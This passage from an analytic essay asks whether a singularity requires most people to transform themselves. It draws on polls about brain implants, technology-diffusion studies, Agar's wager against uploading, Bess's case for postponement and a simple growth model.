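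Lorrey's account implies that mass uptake would prevent a singularity. If a singularity exists only for people who can't see past it, those who transform themselves quickly enough never meet one, and if everybody kept up, nobody would. Sandberg came close to this view in the 2000 thread, writing that a singularity makes things unknowable only for people standing too far away from it. Vinge's point about identity limits this argument. If the change is so great that the original person doesn't survive it in any recognisable form, nobody has kept up, and even the adopters have gone through more than a moving horizon.

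### Four cases

None of the nine meanings of "singularity" that Sandberg found specifies how many people have to change. He puts most of them into three groups: accelerating change, a prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. LessWrong credits Yudkowsky with a similar division, in which Kurzweil represents accelerating change, Vinge the horizon and Good the explosion. Sandberg's list also includes a phase transition, in which humanity might give way to another kind of mind, or society might take on a new form of organisation.

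**A colony that cuts all contact.** Suppose that a thousand people upload themselves, settle on a distant asteroid and improve their minds faster and faster. They never again trade with Earth, send it messages or take anything from it. In 1993 Vinge treated superhumanity as the essence of the singularity, so a singularity has occurred by his definition. Good's feedback loop is also running. But on Earth nobody's work, food or government has changed, and civilisation has not changed either, unless the colony counts as a civilisation of its own. People on Earth can't predict what the colonists will do next, but they can predict the harvest as well as before.

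Vinge took this kind of separation seriously. He suggested that superintelligences might prefer to live somewhere like the surface of a neutron star, and he mentioned a scenario by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which old-style humans keep the Earth while ruthless competition prevails elsewhere. But if the colonists could come back, governments on Earth would have to plan for their return, so human affairs would have changed even if the colonists stayed away. Benford would add that the colonists could not cut contact, because they would need supplies.

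Suppose that one person in a hundred acquires a superhuman mind, and that within five years this group controls most of what the world makes. Whether or not this could happen, it would mean that greater-than-human minds existed and that society had a new form of organisation. Sandberg describes a "metasystem transition", in which a higher level of control forms over systems that used to run separately. The lower systems remain distinct but often come to depend on the larger one, as happened when single cells evolved into many-celled bodies. The other 99 per cent might similarly remain distinct but depend on the transformed group.

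Someone could deny that this transforms civilisation, because nearly everyone still has the same mind and body as before. Suppose that a hundred people each produce one unit of goods a year, and one of them transforms herself and starts producing 150. Average output rises to about 2.5 units, but the typical person still produces one. Neither figure settles the question, because neither shows who controls the energy supply or whose votes still matter. The Industrial Revolution is a better guide. People describe it as a transformation of civilisation, even though in 1850 most of the world's people still lived by farming and few had ever worked in a factory. By that standard, the one per cent would have brought about a singularity, though a very unequal one. Vinge imagined a "third-world" spread through every country, perhaps city block by city block, with acute social strains.

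**A complete replacement of human minds over a century.** Suppose that uploads or machines replace 1 per cent of the original human population each year until no biological human minds remain. This is the clearest phase transition of the four. It also fits part of the oldest description of a singularity, a point beyond which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue". Vinge quotes this from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's account of a conversation with John von Neumann. It is less clear that the change is fast enough. Sandberg notes that a singularity might occur on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. A century is very slow for a computer and longer than most lives, but quick compared with the thousands of years that farming took to spread.

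A takeover of this kind does not need accelerating progress. In a model that Sandberg takes from Yudkowsky, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a constant rate. If nearly everyone scores between 95 and 105 on some scale, and a machine starts at 0 and gains 2 points a year, it trails nearly everyone for more than 47 years and then overtakes them within about five. People would experience being overtaken as a sudden event.

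Uptake is also hard to count in this case because it depends on whether an upload is the same person as the original. If it is, a century of uploading ends with uptake at 100 per cent. If the original person dies, as Spudboy100 fears, the century ends in extinction and no one has adopted the technology.

**A modest enhancement that everyone takes in one year.** Suppose that a safe pill raises intelligence-test scores by five points and the whole world takes it within twelve months. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the number of people above 145 in a population of 8 billion would rise from about 11 million to about 31 million. Research might well speed up. The cleverest person alive might narrowly exceed anyone alive before, which would technically fit Vinge's 2005 description of intellect "that surpasses present-day humans", but he had in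 mind something like the gap between goldfish and people. The pill would also be a one-off advance, in Tymes's terms, because there is no feedback loop unless the extra intelligence leads to a better pill, and then a better one again.

The table sets out the results. It assumes that the new minds in the century-long case are superhuman.

| What makes it a singularity | Sealed colony | One per cent in control | Replacement over a century | Pill for everyone |
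|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than-human minds exist | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| An intelligence explosion occurs | Yes | Only if the group keeps improving itself | Not necessarily | No |
| Most people can't foresee their own future | No | Probably | Partly | No |
| Another kind of mind or order takes over | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Superhuman minds transform civilisation very rapidly | No | Yes | No | No |
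| Most people change themselves rapidly | No | No | No | Yes |

### Counting heads

Only the last of these definitions makes rapid mass uptake part of the meaning of "singularity". By that definition alone, only the pill counts as a singularity, and it is the case that looks least like one. Defenders of the definition would presumably add that the change must produce greater-than-human minds. That requirement excludes the pill, but then none of the four cases is a singularity, including the one in which a hundredth of humanity takes control of the economy in five years.

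The phase-transition definition also implies mass uptake if "humanity gives way" means that every human being must change or disappear. It sets no deadline, so the uptake need not be rapid. A definition based on how most people live requires the change to reach most people, but it could reach them through their jobs, their governments or the price of food, even if they don't adopt the technology themselves.

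Defining a singularity by the share of people transformed can date the event badly. Suppose a transformed one per cent takes control in year 5 and half the population has transformed itself by year 40. Someone who requires a majority would place the singularity in year 40, thirty-five years after power changed hands. The definition also lets refusers prevent a singularity without affecting anything the others do. If 60 per cent of people felt as Tymes's relatives did and never changed their minds, there would be no singularity on this definition, even if the other 40 per cent had remade the planet. And "there will be no singularity" sounds reassuring, but on this definition everything that worried Tymes and Finney could still happen.

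There is some reason to count how many people take part. A change that most of humanity took no part in would not be humanity's own transition in the way that many Extropians hoped, and Sandberg's students had reason to find that disturbing. Calling the change "incomplete" acknowledges this without denying that anything happened. The first premise is reasonable if changing civilisation as a whole means changing how people live and who makes the decisions, but a singularity in that sense might involve the self-transformation of only one person in a hundred.

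## How many people would change themselves, and how soon

The second and third premises are forecasts that only a small minority would transform themselves at first, and that everyone else would take decades to follow, if they followed at all. Nobody can test either forecast directly, because nobody yet sells a way to radically improve the mind. The nearest evidence comes from opinion polls and the spread of earlier inventions, and both must be interpreted with care.

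### What people tell pollsters

The fullest figures come from the United States. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* reports a 2021 survey about brain implants that would let healthy people process information more quickly and accurately. Twenty per cent of adults said they would want one, and 78 per cent said they would not. Fifty-six per cent thought widespread use would be a bad idea for society, and 13 per cent thought it would be a good one. Men were keener than women, and less religious people were keener than the devout, but no more than a third of any of these groups wanted an implant.

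In the same survey of 10,260 adults, 59 per cent said widespread use of brain implants would be more acceptable to them if people could switch their implants on and off. *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains* (Vanian, 2022) overstates this finding by reporting that six in ten would consider such an implant. A person can find widespread use more acceptable without considering an implant for themselves.

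Americans do not seem to be growing more enthusiastic about the idea. When Pew Research Center (2016) asked about a chip that would greatly improve concentration and information processing, 32 per cent wanted it. The later figure is 20 per cent, though the questions differ, so the drop may not be real. In the 2016 survey, 51 per cent also said the chip would be less acceptable if its effects were permanent.

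Willingness to consider a brain chip varies considerably between countries. In February 2024, YouGov (2024) asked between 500 and 2,002 people in each of 17 markets whether they would consider one if it became commercially available. Overall, 20 per cent said they would, but the figure was 11 per cent in the United States and Britain, 35 per cent in Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, and 38 per cent in India. The Indian sample was urban, which may have raised its figure. If these answers predict adoption, the first large group of adopters might be outside the United States, where the most famous implant is made.

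People distinguish sharply between genetic treatment and genetic enhancement. Funk and Hefferon (2018) found in *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies* that 72 per cent of Americans thought it appropriate to change an unborn baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth, but a majority thought that doing so to raise intelligence would take technology too far. In its 2021 survey, Pew Research Center asked only about editing embryos to reduce the risk of disease, so it did not update the finding on intelligence.

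These polls partly support the second premise. Only a minority want an implant, but a fifth of American adults is more than 50 million people. However, saying yes to a pollster doesn't commit anyone to getting one. The product has no price or record of complications yet, and respondents don't know anyone who has had one. Experience with real implants could raise or lower the figure substantially.

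Cryonics gives some idea of how people respond to a real offer rather than a hypothetical one. Companies have sold it since the 1960s and have only thousands of members, although many people say they would like to live much longer. But nobody has ever revived a frozen person, so buyers are paying for something that may never work. An implant that visibly made its owners cleverer would be much easier to sell.

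### Who has an implant now

Counts published by companies and laboratories suggest that about 150 people have the newest brain-computer interfaces, or roughly one person in every 50 million. Most of them are in China. In November 2026 Hong Bo, chief scientist of the Lingang Laboratory, said that about 120 people there had had an interface for more than a month and still had it in place, according to 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article. Synchron, an American company, had reported 10 recipients a year earlier, and Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) records 21 for Neuralink in January 2026. These dates differ, and the total leaves out some research groups.

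All these recipients are patients. Neuralink's first was Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and received his implant in January 2024. It lets him move a cursor by thinking, as Vance describes in *The Merge*. In March 2026 Chinese regulators approved a device from the company Neuracle, the first invasive interface approved for sale anywhere. It drives an air-powered glove that helps people with certain neck injuries grip things. By November doctors had written 12 commercial prescriptions for the device. These implants only restore lost abilities, so they don't count as self-transformation. No one appears to have radically enhanced their mind with an implant.

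The number of people with Neuralink implants has grown quickly from almost nothing. Neuralink implanted its device in three people in 2024, by Tesla Mag's count, and had 12 recipients by September 2025, according to Fox News' *Elon Musk shares plan to mass-produce brain implants for paralysis, neurological disease*. Musk promised high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery for 2026. Yet at the end of October 2026, Tesla Mag's article, which the site updates with each announcement, still gave the January figure of 21.

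Suppose, generously, that the worldwide total doubled every year from 150. It would reach 1 per cent of a population of 8 billion in about 19 years. If it then followed an ordinary S-curve towards everybody, it would pass half the population less than seven years later. The whole process would take decades, but most people would join during a few years near the end. The total may not double 19 times in a row, though, and the polls suggest that well under the whole population would ever join.

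### How long inventions take to arrive

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) measured the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries over two centuries. The technologies included steamships, railways, electricity, telephones, MRI scanners, personal computers and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

The two economists inferred when each country first used each technology from the shape of later figures, such as tonnes of shipping or numbers of telephones. When a technology is new to a country, its use climbs steeply at first, then more slowly. After allowing for differences in income, a country whose curve is flattening faster than another's probably started more recently. The economists fitted the curve to American data first, because they trusted those most, and then found the starting date that best fitted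 each other country (Comin and Hobijn 2008, a draft of the same paper). For steam and motor ships, the estimated dates are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so even the American lag is 25 years.

In the draft, the method produced plausible and precise estimates for only 836 of the 1,278 pairs of country and technology that had enough data. For some of the rest, the curve implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before anyone invented it. The average lag in the draft is 47 years, but the median is 35, because some very late adopters pull the average up.

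For the third premise, the trend matters more than the average. For every ten years later that a technology was invented, the lag between its invention and its arrival in countries was 4.3 years shorter, and this rate was almost the same before and after 1950. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. Some of its estimates follow.

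| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Kidney transplant | 1954 | 14 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric car | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile network | 2009 | 2 |

Later inventions have mostly spread faster, but solar power and electric cars are large exceptions. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the first silicon cell and electric cars from a General Motors prototype, neither of which an ordinary household would have bought. If historians date brain implants from the first crude devices, the lag before wide adoption could also be long, even if a good implant spreads quickly once one exists.

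The trend can't continue in a straight line either. Personal computers took 14 years on average to arrive. If that delay shrank by 4.3 years for each later decade, something invented in about 2006 would have arrived everywhere on the day of its invention. Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that the acceleration must stop at some point.

These lags also measure less than the third premise needs, because they end when a country starts to use a technology, and most of its people may take many more years to follow. The 4G figure especially overstates adoption, because it counts everyone within reach of a signal, including people without a phone.

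### A kidney is closer than a telephone

Of the 31 technologies, organ transplants and heart surgery come closest to altering the body. Kidney transplants took an average of 14 years to reach the 24 countries with usable estimates, the same as personal computers. Liver transplants took 19 years and heart surgery 13. So countries have not been especially slow to adopt drastic operations.

Kidney transplants took about thirty years to go from first success to routine treatment. Surgeons in Boston carried out the first successful one in 1954, between identical twins, whose bodies do not treat each other's organs as foreign. For nearly everyone else, rejection remained a serious danger until better drugs arrived, above all ciclosporin in the early 1980s. Surgeons now transplant more than 100,000 kidneys a year, but that is only about one for every 80,000 people alive. Donors are scarce, and people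 with healthy kidneys have no reason to get a transplant.

That ceiling is the main reason to be careful with medical comparisons. Dying patients accept dangerous surgery because the alternative is worse. An enhancement has to appeal to healthy people and to the regulators who protect them. In Pew's 2021 survey, 83 per cent of Americans wanted brain implants for enhancement to meet a higher standard than existing medical devices. If that meant longer trials, adoption would start later.

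Consumer technology is also a poor guide, because people can usually reverse a decision to adopt it. Someone unsure about a mobile phone can borrow one and stop using it if she dislikes it, but nobody can try being uploaded for a week. People who can't reverse a decision have reason to wait and see how it turns out for others, and if harm might take ten years to appear, they have reason to wait that long.

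Even if every parent began editing embryos tomorrow, about thirty years would pass before half the population carried the change, because half the people in the world are under about 31. It would take longer for half of all workers to carry it. For embryo editing, then, the third premise follows almost entirely from arithmetic, without assuming that anyone is reluctant.

Some differences from earlier technologies suggest that enhancements could spread faster. Electricity needed a grid and cars needed roads, whereas an injection that improved memory would need only a clinic. Many of the longest lags in adoption were also in poor countries. If rich countries adopted an enhancement in five years and everyone else took forty, the average would look slow, but people in rich countries would remember it as fast.

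### Agar's wager

People might also refuse an enhancement because they have thought carefully about it. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that uploading is a bad bet, even for someone who thinks it would probably work. He considers the simplest case, in which the procedure copies a person's psychology into a computer and destroys the brain.

The bet is about whether a computer can be conscious. Kurzweil expects computers to be capable of real thought, but the philosopher John Searle denies that running a program is enough. He imagines himself in a room, following an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in response to the ones he receives. His replies could pass for a native speaker's, even though he understands no Chinese. He thinks a computer is in the same position. If Searle is right, an upload would behave exactly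 like the person it replaced but would not be conscious.

Agar does not try to settle this dispute. He notes that Kurzweil accepts that objective measurement can't fully resolve questions about consciousness. Many philosophers of mind reject Searle's argument, but Agar thinks they should be modest enough not to treat its conclusion as impossible. Someone could defend Kurzweil vigorously in a seminar and still give Searle a 20 per cent chance of being right. This leaves four possible outcomes.

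| | Kurzweil is right | Searle is right |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to upload | A: Alive, with enhancements that leave the brain intact | B: Alive, with the same enhancements |
| Upload | C: Alive, with far greater powers | D: Dead, with an unconscious machine in one's place |

Let p be the probability that Searle is right, and let the letters stand for how good each outcome is. Uploading is the better bet only if

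(1 − p)(C − A) > p(B − D)

The left side is the extra benefit of uploading if it works, weighted by the chance that it does. The right side is the harm of dying, weighted by the chance that uploading fails. The benefit has to exceed a quarter of the harm when p is 0.2, but only about a hundredth when p is 0.01. A small doubt is therefore not enough to make uploading irrational. Agar recognises this, and says that his wager differs from Pascal's, in which an infinite reward makes the exact probability unimportant. He has to show that the harm is very large and the benefit fairly small.

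Agar argues that people offered uploading would have a lot to lose, because they will probably have long lives ahead of them. He draws on the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who imagines new treatments extending people's lives by more than a year every year, so that they might expect to live a thousand years. Agar does not vouch for this forecast, but he thinks such treatments are likely to come before uploading, which requires a complete understanding of the brain and a way to turn all its relevant workings into computation.

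Agar compares two lottery tickets to show that the benefit is small. One gives a one-in-ten chance of $1 million, and the other a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. Both have an average payout of $100,000, but most people prefer the first, because a million dollars already buys most of what they want. Similarly, modest enhancements would let people stay healthy, learn languages easily and play better bridge, and few people now have desires that only a vastly greater mind could satisfy. People with such minds might also stop caring about their old attachments, and parents would find it chilling that they might soon not care about their children's welfare.

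Agar thinks it would not help to wait for others to upload first and then ask them how it went, because the uploads would insist that they were conscious whether or not they were. He is equally doubtful about testing one part of the brain at a time. If surgeons replaced the part that does multiplication, the patient would still be aware of the answer, and might not be able to tell whether the implant was thinking or merely delivering results.

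The claim about the benefit is the weakest part of the argument. It is plausible for someone who wants to be healthy and to play better bridge, but much less so for many Extropians, who wanted the things that Agar thinks few people desire. With the same 20 per cent doubt, they could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. The wager therefore explains well why most people might refuse, but not why everybody would, which is roughly what the second premise needs.

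Agar also makes an exception for people who are about to die, since they have little to lose. If uploading came before the longevity treatments, this exception would cover many people. About 60 million people die each year, and if one in ten of them chose to upload, there would be 60 million uploads after a decade, which is a large number even though it is less than 1 per cent of humanity.

The wager has little bearing on other kinds of self-transformation. Agar expects people to accept electronic replacements for peripheral parts of the mind, such as those that process vision, but to stop before replacing the parts that matter to conscious experience. Many people who refuse to upload could therefore still be far more capable than anyone today. The wager also does not apply to a copy made without destroying the brain, since the original stays alive. Agar opposes that too, but because he thinks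 ordinary people and uploads whose powers kept growing could probably not live together under a stable agreement.

### Bess's case for waiting

Agar asks what a prudent individual would do. The historian Michael Bess considers prudence for a whole society, and in *Artificial Intelligence, Bioenhancement, and the Singularity* (2016) he recommends postponing radical self-modification. He points out that the shifts from stone to metal and from hunting to farming took centuries or longer, which gave people time to develop new values and habits. He expects the shift to radical self-modification to take four or five decades, or a century at most.

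Bess has several worries about that pace. If only the rich can afford the best enhancements, the gap between rich and poor will widen. People may form groups according to how they have altered themselves, and the groups may come into conflict. Fine control over moods could turn people into emotional puppets. Bess thinks the combined strain could destabilise civilisation, so he wants society to wait until it has had time to judge the consequences and get used to them. He would postpone human-level AI for the same reason.

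Like defenders of the slow-transition claim, Bess expects the change to arrive piecemeal over many decades, but he regards even that as dangerously sudden. Laws and customs may fail to keep up with a transition that is too slow to count as a singularity.

His case is also easier to accept for humanity as a whole than for oneself. A woman who agrees with it gains nothing by being the only person in her office without an implant. Her refusal won't slow civilisation down, and she may lose a promotion over it. Waiting works only if most people do it together, and Bess does not explain how to get them to. He says more about what would push people to change themselves: greed, envy, the wish to see loved ones succeed, companies seeking profit, and libertarians who defend everyone's right to do it. Although his advice supports the third premise, the behaviour he predicts counts against it.

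### "Upload or else"

On the Extropians' email list in late 1998, Yudkowsky predicted that nothing recognisably mortal would be left in the Solar System by 2050 at the latest, unless a war destroyed civilisation first. A contributor called Shaun doubted that every mortal would want to upload, even if they could, because people were generally stubborn and short-sighted and the stigma was too great.

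Wolfkin, who summed up his view as "upload or else", replied that Shaun was right about what people wanted but that it would not matter. He thought most of humanity would probably never upload, but that even a mind of ordinary human intelligence would be extraordinarily competitive if it ran ten times as fast. If a small percentage of transhumans competed for the Earth's resources, all the remaining humans would lose, along with some of the other transhumans.

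Wolfkin thought nanotechnology was 5 to 20 years away and that posthumans might follow within weeks, but 28 years later nobody has built the self-replicating machine he had in mind. The argument about competition doesn't depend on those dates, though it assumes that a few fast minds could seize physical resources, which Benford would have denied.

Wolfkin expected most people to refuse to upload and to suffer for it, so "upload or else" is not a prediction that nearly everyone will upload. In such a world, the share of minds that are posthuman can grow much larger than the share of people who chose to become posthuman. Suppose that 5 people in 100 upload and the other 95 never agree to. If hardship halves the number of refusers, uptake rises from 5 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. If instead the uploads copy themselves until there are 95 of them, half of all minds are uploads.

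Competition for jobs and status might do more to change people's minds. Bess expects enhancements to keep raising the standard of normal performance, so that people have to keep upgrading to stay level. In Pew's 2021 survey of Americans, 60 per cent thought that most people would feel pressure to get a brain chip if chips became widespread, and 62 per cent thought chips would make people more productive at work.

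Whether such pressure produces mass uptake depends on how many people must have an implant before others feel it. Suppose that 20 per cent of people want an implant whatever others do. Another 20 per cent will get one once 15 per cent of the population has, a further 20 per cent once 35 per cent has, and the remaining 40 per cent never will. The first group is large enough to bring in the second, the two together bring in the third, and uptake reaches 60 per cent. If the second group instead waits for 25 per cent, uptake stops at 20 per cent. Pollsters who ask people what they want today, when nobody has an implant, would get the same answers from both populations.

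People can also resist this kind of pressure through the law. Pew notes that some American states have already banned employers from requiring workers to have microchips or other implants. Such a ban would probably slow adoption but not stop it, because workers who refuse implants would still have to compete with those who volunteer.

### Small steps

People who would refuse one enormous change might accept a series of small ones. In July 1999, someone posting to the Extropians' list as den Otter suggested developing uploading and then using it on everyone in the project simultaneously, so that at least some people had a chance to become posthuman. Billy Brown (1999), in *longevity vs singularity*, answered that uploading was much harder than its supporters realised, and that it would be better to start with neural interfaces and other enhancements of the living brain, which could begin to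 raise intelligence long before anyone could upload. Uploading would then be a gradual transition instead of a single choice. By the time a complete upload was possible, he thought, a significant fraction of the population should already be running mostly in software, with the physical brain as one specialised device among many.

Den Otter (1999) agreed in his reply. He wrote that he had meant the whole range of interfaces and enhancements, and that he strongly preferred the gradual approach over scanning a brain, which he thought would upload only a copy.

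Pew's figures on what Americans would allow give this idea some support, at least for the early steps. In 2021, 77 per cent favoured brain implants that help paralysed people to move, and 64 per cent favoured using them to treat mental decline in old age. Support fell to 32 per cent for turning thoughts into text and 25 per cent for searching the internet by thought. But each step might change how people see the next. Someone whose grandmother has an implant for her memory may be less alarmed by one that improves a healthy memory. This remains a guess, because no survey has yet followed people through such a sequence.

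Replacing the brain in small steps would not remove Agar's objection. He counts gradual replacement as uploading once electronics carry most of a person's psychology. If Searle is right, gradual replacement would resemble Alzheimer's disease, except that the patient would still perform every task and never notice the loss. Suppose the replacement took twenty operations, each covering a twentieth of the brain. If the possible gain and loss were spread evenly, each operation would offer the same odds as replacing the whole brain at once, so if the full replacement is a bad bet, each operation is too.

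The early operations might sharpen sight or hearing at little risk to conscious thought, and Agar expects people to accept these and then stop. Brown assumes that many will continue, perhaps because no single operation seems decisive. Samantha Atkins saw self-improvement as a series of steps, so she would probably side with Brown. Tymes would probably side with Agar, because he saw no small steps between wanting a normal lifespan and wanting to live for ever.

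Even if Brown is right about where people end up, getting there may be slow. Most people would want to see that one step was safe before they took the next. If there were ten steps and they waited five years each time, the process would take fifty years. Enthusiasts who did not wait would be several operations ahead of everyone else for most of that time.

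## The arithmetic of gradual spread

The slow-transition claim assumes that civilisation changes at roughly the pace of adoption, and a small model can show when that is true. The model's numbers are invented for illustration, and it measures change by total economic output, which is a crude proxy for how people live and who makes the decisions.

### When the gain stays the same

Let s be uptake, written as a fraction between 0 and 1. Each untransformed person produces 1 unit a year and each transformed person produces k units, so k is the adopters' gain. Average output per person is then

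Y = 1 + (k − 1)s

If k is 10 and a tenth of the population has changed, Y is 1.9, so output has nearly doubled. Uptake follows a logistic curve, the simplest kind of S-curve:

ds/dt = r · s · (1 − s)

While adopters are rare, their number grows at nearly the rate r, like savings earning interest. Dividing the change in Y by Y gives the growth rate of output:

growth = r(k − 1)s(1 − s) / (1 + (k − 1)s)

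Growth is low at the start, when hardly anyone has changed, and low at the end, when hardly anyone is left. To find the peak, set the derivative with respect to s to zero. This gives 1 − 2s − (k − 1)s² = 0, and the positive solution is s = 1/(√k + 1). At that point Y equals √k, and

peak growth = r(√k − 1) / (√k + 1)

The fraction is always less than 1, so output never grows faster than r, however large k is. If q is the transformed group's share of output, the growth equation reduces to r(q − s). Growth is therefore r times the gap between the group's share of output and its share of the population, and that gap can't exceed 1.

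The growth constant r has to be about 0.17 for uptake to go from 1 to 90 per cent in 40 years. A plausible k is harder to choose. More's point about waiting suggests that a mind a thousand times faster might have a k of only 10, while one that never had to wait might have a k of 1,000. With the 40-year spread, growth peaks at about 9 per cent a year for k = 10 and 16 per cent for k = 1,000. If the spread takes 5 years instead, r is about 1.36, and growth for k = 10 peaks at about 71 per cent. These rates compound continuously, so 71 per cent would double output in just under a year.

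| Adopters' gain, k | Uptake when growth peaks | Peak growth, 40-year spread | Peak growth, 20-year spread | Peak growth, 5-year spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 3% | 6% | 23% |
| 10 | 24% | 9% | 18% | 71% |
| 100 | 9% | 14% | 28% | 111% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 16% | 32% | 128% |
| No limit | Near 0% | 17% | 34% | 136% |

Peak growth less than doubles when the gain rises from 10 to 1,000, but it increases eightfold when the spread shortens from 40 years to 5.

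*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, the world economy would double every two or three years, compared with every 20 to 30 years now, according to Open Philanthropy, which published the report. A yearly rise of 30 per cent is a continuous rate of about 26 per cent, so r must be above 0.26 for growth to be explosive. Uptake must therefore go from 1 to 90 per cent in less than 26 years, whatever the gain, and in about 13 years if k is 10. By this definition, and leaving aside any growth that would have happened anyway, the slow-transition claim is correct as long as k is fixed and uptake follows a logistic curve over several decades.

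Even then, the economy grows fastest well before most people have adopted. In the 40-year spread, the number of new adopters each year peaks at 50 per cent uptake, 27 years after uptake passed 1 per cent. Output growth peaks 20 years after that 1 per cent mark if k is 10, and 7 years after it if k is 1,000, when 97 per cent of people have not yet adopted.

The electrification of American factories roughly fits the model with a small k. According to David (1990), electric motors provided under 5 per cent of the factories' mechanical drive in 1900 and took about two more decades to reach half. That implies an r of about 0.15. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* dates the surge in manufacturing productivity that came with electrification to the years after the First World War, when uptake was near half. With a k of 2, growth should peak at 41 per cent uptake, so the timing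 is about right, though a single case that includes a world war is weak confirmation.

### A small group that grows quickly

The bound depends on the transformed group's growth rate, not its size. For any fixed k and any uptake curve, output grows by a smaller percentage each year than the group does. On a logistic curve, a slow finish implies a slow start because the same r governs both, but real uptake might begin quickly and then stall.

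If k = 1,000 and the number of adopters doubles every year from one person in ten thousand, uptake reaches 1 per cent in less than seven years and average output rises from 1.1 to 11. That tenfold rise would happen even if the other 99 per cent took another forty years to join or never did. With k = 10, the same early growth in adopters would raise output by only 9 per cent. So a small minority can produce a fast change even if the gain per adopter is fixed, but that gain has to be enormous.

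### A jump in output or a lasting rise in growth

In his comment for the 1998 symposium, Hanson distinguished a one-time jump in output from a lasting rise in its growth rate. If people can do various calculations faster, because they are cleverer or run on faster hardware, some kinds of production become cheaper and world output jumps once, but it does not necessarily grow faster afterward.

With a fixed k, the model produces only a one-time jump in output. Once everyone has changed, output is k times what it was, and growth returns to the rate it would have had without the transformation. The speed of diffusion determines how steep the jump is, but not its final height. This holds for both the 5-year and 40-year spreads, even though growth in the 5-year spread briefly far exceeds Davidson's threshold.

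A steep jump in output might still be a singularity. At the present pace of doubling every 20 to 30 years, world output would take 66 to 100 years to rise tenfold. If most of that rise happened within five years, many people would call it a very rapid transformation of civilisation, even if growth was ordinary afterwards. Hanson's distinction matters more to anyone who expects a singularity to begin permanently faster growth, as Good's feedback loop suggests.

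He did not rule out lasting rises. In a later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he describes history as a series of economic eras separated by abrupt transitions, each of which drastically raised the growth rate, and suggests that another may be close. In the model, a lasting rise requires transformed people to keep improving, which a fixed k leaves out.

### When the gain keeps growing

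Tymes expected them to do exactly that, by upgrading themselves without end. If k rises over time, output growth gains a second term:

growth = r(q − s) + q × (growth rate of k)

The first term is the same as before and comes from new people joining. The second comes from existing adopters becoming more productive, and it depends on their share of output rather than their share of the population.

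If 1 per cent of people have changed and k is 99, one transformed person produces as much as the other 99 people put together, so q is one half. If k doubles every year, its continuous growth rate is about 69 per cent, and the second term is about 35 per cent a year. With a 40-year spread, new adopters add another 8 per cent. The economy is therefore well past Davidson's threshold while 99 per cent of the population has yet to change.

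If uptake stopped at 1 per cent and k kept doubling, k would reach 3,168 after five years. Average output would rise from about 2 units to nearly 33, and the 1 per cent would produce 97 per cent of it. Growth would approach 69 per cent a year and stay near that rate for as long as k kept doubling. The slow-transition claim fails in this case, although its forecasts about uptake are correct.

The counterexample requires k to grow much faster than uptake. If transformed people improved by 10 per cent a year from an ordinary starting point, they would need 48 years to reach a k of 99, by which time even a 40-year diffusion would be complete. Their continued improvement would then add only about 5 percentage points to growth. Slow self-improvement therefore leaves the slow-transition claim mostly intact.

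Nobody can measure k, but economists have measured something similar for machines. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a draft paper by Jones and Tonetti (2026), derives an equation of almost the same form for total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers or equipment can't explain. Productivity growth equals a baseline plus capital's share of income multiplied by the gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement at their tasks. In American private business between 1950 and 2023, capital received about 35 per cent of income and the gap was about 3.6 percentage points a year. Multiplying the two gives about 1.3 per cent a year, roughly all the productivity growth in that period. In the computer industry, the gap was 9.5 points.

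These estimates are less reliable than they look, because Jones and Tonetti had to ask ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had been automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". But the estimates would have to be wrong by a very large factor to make yearly doubling seem normal. If k grew as fast as the gap in the computer industry, a group producing half of all output would add less than 5 percentage points to annual growth.

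Hanson argued in the symposium that people make the easiest improvements first, which is a reason to expect k to grow more slowly over time. Students learn the most valuable concepts early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually declines. Average scores on intelligence tests rose greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers made engineers far more capable, yet chips did not improve any faster, because the design work got harder too. All his examples involve ordinary brains, and a person who could redesign the brain itself might find a new supply of easy improvements. That possibility is the main reason to take a fast-growing k seriously, but it is not evidence that k would double even once a year.

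### Work that only the untransformed do

So far the two groups' outputs have simply been added together, as if a brilliant minority could make up for anything the majority failed to produce. In practice, most goods need several kinds of work. Let A be the amount of work the transformed do and B the amount of a different kind that only untransformed people do, and let output be

Y = 2 / (1/A + 1/B)

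If A and B are both 1, Y is 1. Now hold B at 1 and let A rise.

| Work by the transformed, A | Output, Y | Their share of income | Growth rate while A doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 35% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 6% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 0.7% |
| No limit | 2.00 | 0% | 0% |

Even unlimited work by the transformed group only doubles output, because all production still needs the other kind of work. The last column is again a share multiplied by a growth rate. When the outputs were added, the group's share rose towards 100 per cent as k rose. Here it falls towards zero, because the group's work becomes so plentiful that a little more of it is worth almost nothing.

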